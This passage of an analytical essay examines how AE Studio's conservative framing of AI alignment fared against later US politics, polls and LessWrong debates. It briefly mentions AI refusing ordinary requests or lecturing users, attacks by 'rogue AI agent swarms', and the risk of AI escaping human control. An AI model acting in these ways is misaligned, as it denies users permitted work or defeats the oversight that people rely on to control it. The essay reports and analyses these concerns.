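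AE Studio's version still says that advanced AI poses real risks, that some alignment techniques will have downsides, and, in a footnote, that RLHF has serious shortcomings. But it compares halting AI to ordering the tides to stop, and leaves out the company's view that a pause might become plausible. It also presents ten encouraging results without the warning that the methods behind them probably won't work on the systems that worry AE Studio most.

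It isn't clear from the texts why the footnotes are missing from AE Studio's site. Rosenblatt may have wanted a simpler article for a site that clients also read, and neither version includes what AE Studio tells lawmakers in private. Still, the caveats appeared only on LessWrong, where readers were most likely to know them already. Both versions advise against "avoiding hard truths" with conservatives, which was a good reason to keep the two footnotes on AE Studio's site.

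### Trump and the people around him

In the 2024 essay, the authors made several forecasts about Trump's circle but warned that these were "extremely high-variance characters". Trump had suggested that "super duper AI" was plausible and frightening, so they concluded that he was probably sympathetic to the basic concern.

The first signs from the Trump administration were discouraging. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance tried to shift the conversation from AI safety to "AI opportunity", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the speech "bracing". AE Studio described both reactions in its February essay, but thought Washington was taking advanced AI more seriously because of the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Stargate, a $500 billion American computing project. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was more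 encouraging for AE Studio's agenda. It recommended that the defence research agency DARPA lead a research programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. This overlaps with what AE Studio wanted, though the recommendation did not itself provide funding.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a sharp change of course. In August an official said the administration had finalised its framework for these assessments, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

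In September, the leaders of several AI companies publicly asked for more government oversight. Trump responded that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that Trump had supported faster AI development from the start, and had come to see the boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Trump also said that day that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026).

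The forecast that Trump would sympathise with the basic concern has therefore failed, at least judging by his own statements. His actions are harder to classify. He accepted government testing before release and signed safety standards, but both are voluntary. He doesn't object to government power over AI companies as such. He boasted of having "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and his administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But in September he rejected the claim that AI might escape human control, the claim AE Studio most needed him to accept.

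AE Studio had hoped that the race with China would be a reason for care, but Trump cited it to dismiss the warnings, saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Basu lists the race, and a vision of American supremacy built on speed, among the things that make AI so attractive to Trump. Evidently, a listener can accept everything in AE Studio's fourth frame except the part about alignment.

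The essay also mentions Ivanka Trump, who had considerable sway over her father in his first term. She had endorsed *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's series of essays predicting AGI within a few years, and had started a website about AI. Basu's account of Trump's allies on AI names Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but not her. That is only weak evidence about her influence, but Sacks was clearly using his to oppose the alarm about AI, which he attributed to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. His suspicion supports the authors' view that the messenger matters, though it also suggests that the conservative messengers had not persuaded him.

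The authors thought Elon Musk would have some influence on the administration and very probably understood the danger. They were right about his opinions. ABC News names him among the technology leaders asking for more oversight in September 2026, and he attended the White House lunch on the day Trump signed the voluntary standards. But Trump's posts were a reply to Musk and the others, so whatever influence Musk had did not change the president's mind.

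### Republicans in Congress

Congressional Republicans were more divided. In 2025 the House passed, on party lines, a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate removed it from Trump's main budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, gives an insider's account of the conservatives who helped to defeat it. He calls conservative AI policy "virtually non-existent" until quite recently, and says that by then it had room for perhaps a couple of dozen people, many of whom had organised against the ban in a group chat. His account independently supports AE Studio's claim that few people were doing such work, at least on the conservative side. The prospect of the ban also made some on the right nervous about what might go wrong with AI, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*.

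Littlejohn's allies made a different case from AE Studio's. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should not override state laws until it had passed its own safeguards for families, workers and communities. They went on to found the Alliance for a Better Future, which campaigns on children's use of AI companions, on jobs and on keeping AI under democratic control. Littlejohn mentions national security and compares good regulation to army engineers channelling a river so that it doesn't flood, but he never says that protecting people will make AI more capable. The defeat of the ban shows that conservatives could oppose the industry openly and win, but not which conservative argument works best, because the coalition that defeated it, as Littlejohn describes it, crossed party lines.

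Trump returned to the issue that December, directing his administration by executive order to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue* (2026) argues that the order put the interests of technology companies above those of populist voters and could divide Trump's movement.

By April 2026 some Republicans were asking about extinction in public. At a House roundtable, Eli Crane of Arizona, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but said the federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research". The account of the roundtable on a Democratic member's website (Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk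 about AI* (2026)) also describes a Republican who worried that an AI with moral scruples might stop US forces from taking lethal action.

By September 2026, three bills with Republican sponsors dealt directly with dangerous AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced systems for risks including loss of control. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu wanted to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The third bill, from Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety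 group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that none of the three had enough support to pass. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with a Democrat but doubted it would gain support. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator who disagreed with Trump's talk of a hoax, called for "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which the industry would work out how to regulate itself and Congress might later write some of the rules into law.

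The essay claimed that Republican lawmakers could take AGI risk seriously, and some did, including a few who were willing to write legislation. The authors predicted less well what those lawmakers would want. They had found Republicans sceptical of regulation and keen on research, but the three bills are mostly about testing, disclosure and the power to shut systems down. They had also worried about growing partisanship, citing a 2024 letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures that five Democrats and no Republicans signed. Two years later, every major proposal had sponsors from both parties, even while Trump was blaming Democrats for the panic.

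Events probably did more than any meeting to bring this about. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links the renewed interest to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In a letter asking for a vote on their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about what such systems could do. The concrete cases that AE Studio's procedure uses had become much better since 2024. None of these accounts credits the company with changing a lawmaker's mind, though they might not mention it if it had.

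Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The unified Republican government that prompted the essay will therefore end in January 2027, with two years left in Trump's term. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats who want a law on AI risk will still have to persuade Republicans.

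## How LessWrong readers responded

Most readers who commented on the strategy in *Making a conservative case for alignment* liked the idea of talking to Republicans. One thought it might be the most important alignment idea in a while, and another called the work critically important for the next four years. Even the critic who wrote the long rebuttal of the negative alignment tax was glad someone was working across party lines. This critic found it easier to imagine Trump than Harris doing the right thing about AI, because the standard was high and an unpredictable president seemed more likely to meet it.

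About half of the comment text belongs to a side argument over pronouns, atheism and the norms of the rationalist community, the social circle around LessWrong. It began when a reader, struck by how few conservatives AE Studio's survey had found, suggested a reason. Berg answered several objections to the strategy but stayed out of that argument.

### Whether naming a party makes things worse

One commenter thought AE Studio shouldn't have mentioned conservatives at all. The commenter reasoned that an argument that exploits something peculiar to one political group will almost unavoidably offend another, and an argument that doesn't could have left politics out. Careful wording wouldn't help, in the commenter's view, because nuance gets lost once an argument reaches the public, as it did in the American fight over covid masks. The commenter added that the damage is hard to undo, since anyone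 who tries to correct a partisan argument usually has to talk about parties again, and compared this to a bug in a glue trap that gets another leg stuck each time it pushes to free itself.

Berg replied that AI safety had already been politicized. For almost a year, he wrote, the left had been attaching progressive causes to it, and the right had increasingly come to see the whole subject as "woke BS" that stifled innovation. Very few people had explained why AI risk should matter to someone on the right, so he and his co-authors did.

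Another reader took Berg's side and compared AI with climate change. This reader argued that people who worry about AGI were already heavily partisan, and that if they stayed that way they would communicate badly with the incoming government and help turn a sensible discussion into a partisan fight. A commenter with a similar view went further, guessing that Democrats would take up AI safety and suggesting that it might be better to put existential risk "on the conservative side" for the next four years. That would tie the issue to a different party, which is close to what the first reader feared.

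The glue-trap argument leaves out a third possibility, that an argument can stress something one group especially values without annoying anyone else. Few progressives, for example, object to keeping AGI under human control. But Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins also contrasted Trump with Harris and her "DEI-flavored" (diversity, equity and inclusion) remarks on AI risk, and dismissed "less serious attempts to just make AI woke". A Democrat could agree with everything they wrote about AI and still resent these asides, which they could have cut without weakening their case.

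Polls taken since then show Republicans and Democrats about equally worried about AI. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Two years earlier, Republicans had been more worried by about 13 points. Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polling efforts that found similar agreement between the parties. Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, and stood at 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

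The agreement in 2025 may have been temporary, though, because Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023 while Democratic concern had risen by 5. Citing the Axios Harris reputation poll, the Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had since become far more hostile. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

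The parties also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 54% of Democrats. Pew's survey of 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI* (2026) again found Democrats more sceptical of the US government's ability to regulate AI, which Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents as a reversal. This is probably partly because people trust a government more when their own party runs it.

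*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican and Democratic officials already disagreed more about what to do about AI than about its effects. Even so, by 2023 a majority of the Republican officials supported government regulation. Voters don't clearly favor either party on the issue. In an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026).

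The commenter had feared a lasting public split over the danger of AI. By mid-2026 that split had not appeared, but the public had split over AI companies. The administration's embrace of the industry during that time is a likelier cause than anything AI safety advocates wrote. The polls are also weak evidence about the essay's effect, because they covered daily life, companies and regulators rather than extinction, and too few people read LessWrong for one essay to change the results.

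To find out how a partisan frame affects listeners, researchers would have to give different people different versions of the same argument about AI risk. No published experiment appears to do this with AE Studio's frames. The closest is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to change the minds of 2,144 Americans, each of whom held an economic view at odds with the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, a quarter of them saw a blank screen, while others read that the model might be biased. The strongest warning included a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from the party the respondent opposed. The main finding is that people are harder to persuade when they think the speaker is politically biased.

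This fits AE Studio's advice to send genuine conservatives to talk to conservatives. It also fits the glue-trap objection, since a Democrat who reads about "woke" AI has also been warned about the speaker. But the participants were talking to a chatbot about economics, so a senator who hears about AGI from a visitor may react differently.

### Whose values an aligned AI would serve

The most useful comment for AE Studio was a section-by-section response to the essay from the sceptic of AI doom who had been voting for conservatives. This reader thought the approach would be "somewhat persuasive" if conservatives could first be convinced that AI would soon be powerful, which looked difficult in 2024.

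The suspicion that alignment serves left-leaning companies already affected how this reader used AI. There were many things the reader would never ask an AI, "fairly or not", assuming it would answer with left-wing rhetoric or not do as it was told. The reader called this a clear alignment failure and complained that nobody in the field seemed to care. The reader also warned AE Studio about its allies, saying that many were far from conservative and often seemed to hate conservatives.

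Berg had agreed that alignment with the user makes a system better, but a safe system can't always side with its user. He had earlier credited RLHF with stopping models from telling anyone who asks how to make anthrax. A conservative might well accept that refusal and still object when a model won't write a joke about a Democrat, but in both cases a company has decided what its users may have. The reader's complaint is therefore partly about which requests companies choose to refuse, and better alignment techniques would only help companies enforce whatever they chose.

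*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, suggests where conservatives might draw the line. The researchers predicted that Republicans would oppose AI moderation meant to reduce bias or promote social ideals, but would be more willing to accept moderation for safety, which fits conservative concerns about security and protection. This was a hypothesis rather than a result. If it is right, AE Studio would benefit from not associating the word "alignment" with anything that sounds like correcting people's opinions.

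Two other commenters discussed whether it is easier to align an AI with one group than with everybody. The first thought it was regrettable but inevitable that an AGI would serve a few people, because "do what this person says" is a much simpler target than the good of all humanity. They added that if those people had any compassion and sense, they could later use the AGI to build one that served everyone. The second replied that groups rarely have clearly stated ideologies, and that in practice many people with differing views correct a model until its behavior is generally acceptable. The first agreed, and said they had meant a group of something like five people authorised to give the AGI instructions.

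An AGI that follows instructions would solve the sceptic's problem only if the sceptic were the one giving them. An AGI that obeys five people might never lecture anyone about politics, but a conservative who distrusts AI companies would want to know who those people were.

### Religion and the shortage of conservatives

One reader noticed that the essay never mentions Christianity and took this as a sign that the authors might not understand the median conservative. Berg replied that they were addressing policymakers and thinkers in Washington. That explains why they hadn't set out to reach ordinary churchgoers, but it doesn't explain why religion should be irrelevant to policymakers, many of whom are religious themselves and answer to religious voters.

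Readers also argued about why the field has so few conservatives. The reader who started the argument blamed the expectation that members use people's preferred pronouns. Another blamed the militant atheism of LessWrong's early years, which would have put conservatives off long before pronouns were an issue. Others pointed to the influence of progressive Berkeley on the community's in-person events, or to the number of transgender members, which might by itself lead some on the right to look elsewhere. Several readers disputed whether the pronoun expectation was a rule or only a custom. The EA Forum has an explicit policy, but nobody could find one for LessWrong. The evidence was mostly personal experience, and none of it separates the effects of the different causes.

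Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, focused more on the consequences than the cause. In *AI #91*, published six days after the essay, he discussed it under the heading "The Quest for Sane Regulations" and put the congressional commission's proposal to race to AGI under "The Quest for Insane Regulations". He accepted AE Studio's report of success and thought that framing the issue in a way Republicans could support was "super doable". He wrote that AI safety need not become partisan, and that if it did, either party might end up on the worried side.

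Mowshowitz thought the main problem was that almost everyone available to do the work finds some conservative positions abhorrent and won't compromise on them, "for better or worse". He wanted more people willing to enter conservative spaces "to varying degrees". This is less demanding than AE Studio's call for genuine conservatives, and more practical for a field that has so few. But it also increases the chance that Republicans will meet someone who seems to be pretending, which AE Studio had warned against.

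### A conservative case for a ban

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative, used a partly religious argument in a speech on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the text. The movement had helped JD Vance rise to prominence, and its conference drew the kind of Washington conservatives AE Studio wanted to reach. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staffers. Priests, ministers and rabbis gave benedictions, and Miller thought most attendees identified as Christian.

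Miller's subject was artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans. He argued that it would ruin five things national conservatives care about:

1. Survival. People don't understand how the systems work and might not be able to control them. Miller put the chance of doom at well over 50%.
2. Education. AI tutors would let companies teach their own values to the next generation.
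3. Work. ASI would take every existing job and every new one, and leave families dependent on welfare.
4. Marriage. Artificial partners would be so attractive that young people would stop wanting human ones.
5. Religion. Developers would treat ASI as a god, though it could offer no real love, mercy or salvation.

He spent little time on extinction because, he said, many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about it. The other four points describe what he called the industry's best case, in which humanity survives. This partly avoids the obstacle the sceptic on LessWrong had identified, since a listener who finds an AI takeover absurd may still worry about jobs and children. But the listener still has to believe that AI will become capable enough to replace every worker, which the sceptic also doubted.

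The speech also leads to a very different request from AE Studio's. If the problem with ASI is that it would take over work, courtship and worship, making it obedient doesn't help, because people could lose all three to a machine that did exactly what they asked.

| | AE Studio | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Central premise | Alignment can make advanced AI safe, and perhaps more capable | ASI would ruin what conservatives value even if humanity survived |
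| Audience | Lawmakers, congressional staffers and think tank researchers | A conference of politicians, staffers, religious leaders and media figures |
| Values | Inherited institutions, innovation, national strength | Survival, education, work, marriage, faith |
| China | Lead on both capabilities and safety | Persuade both countries to stop |
| Request | Public money for alignment research, with light regulation | A global ban with strict enforcement, and stigma for developers |

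Miller argued that the US and China are racing towards the same cliff, and that neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban once both understood this. His conclusion follows only if both governments believe that nobody can control an ASI. A government that thought it could, perhaps because its own alignment research was going well, would still have a reason to build one in secret.

Miller considered his speech "pretty successful", citing good questions, many conversations and interest from conservative media. Like AE Studio's account of its meetings, this is a self-assessment, and it doesn't show that anyone came to support a ban.

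Kaj Sotala had expected to strongly approve of Miller's speech, since appealing to conservatives in their own language seemed a good goal, but he found it largely an attack on everyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community. Miller had named rationalists among those who put their faith in ASI instead of religion. Sotala thought that listeners who believed Miller would discount the people who had worked hardest to understand the technical problem. Miller answered that regulation and treaties weren't enough, and that moral stigma was the main tool available. He saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing reckless development, and said companies often used such work to look responsible while they pushed ahead.

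That answer dismisses the kind of research AE Studio wants Republicans to fund. A senator who heard both conservative cases would get conflicting accounts of alignment research, as the solution in AE Studio's case and as often a cover for the problem in the other.

Sotala also raised a version of the glue-trap objection. Miller had said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue, but then described it as something liberals were doing to conservatives, which might lead liberals who heard him to support AI. Miller replied that he was choosing arguments to suit his audience, and would talk to liberals about inequality instead. But he had published the speech on a forum where many liberals would read it, and he could have focused on topics conservatives care about without calling the people trying to build ASI "our political enemies".

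Another reader asked whether Miller shared his audience's fear of atheism. Miller said he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic, but thought that many people in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach believers. He can speak as a genuine conservative on AE Studio's terms, though his agnosticism may make it harder for him to speak for the faith he defended.

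Sotala suggested how Miller could have made the point about marriage without the hostility. He could have told the audience that even liberals, who don't usually talk about the sanctity of marriage, had begun to worry about people forming delusional attachments to chatbots that flatter them. The speech would still have appealed to a conservative value, but presented liberals as allies on this issue.
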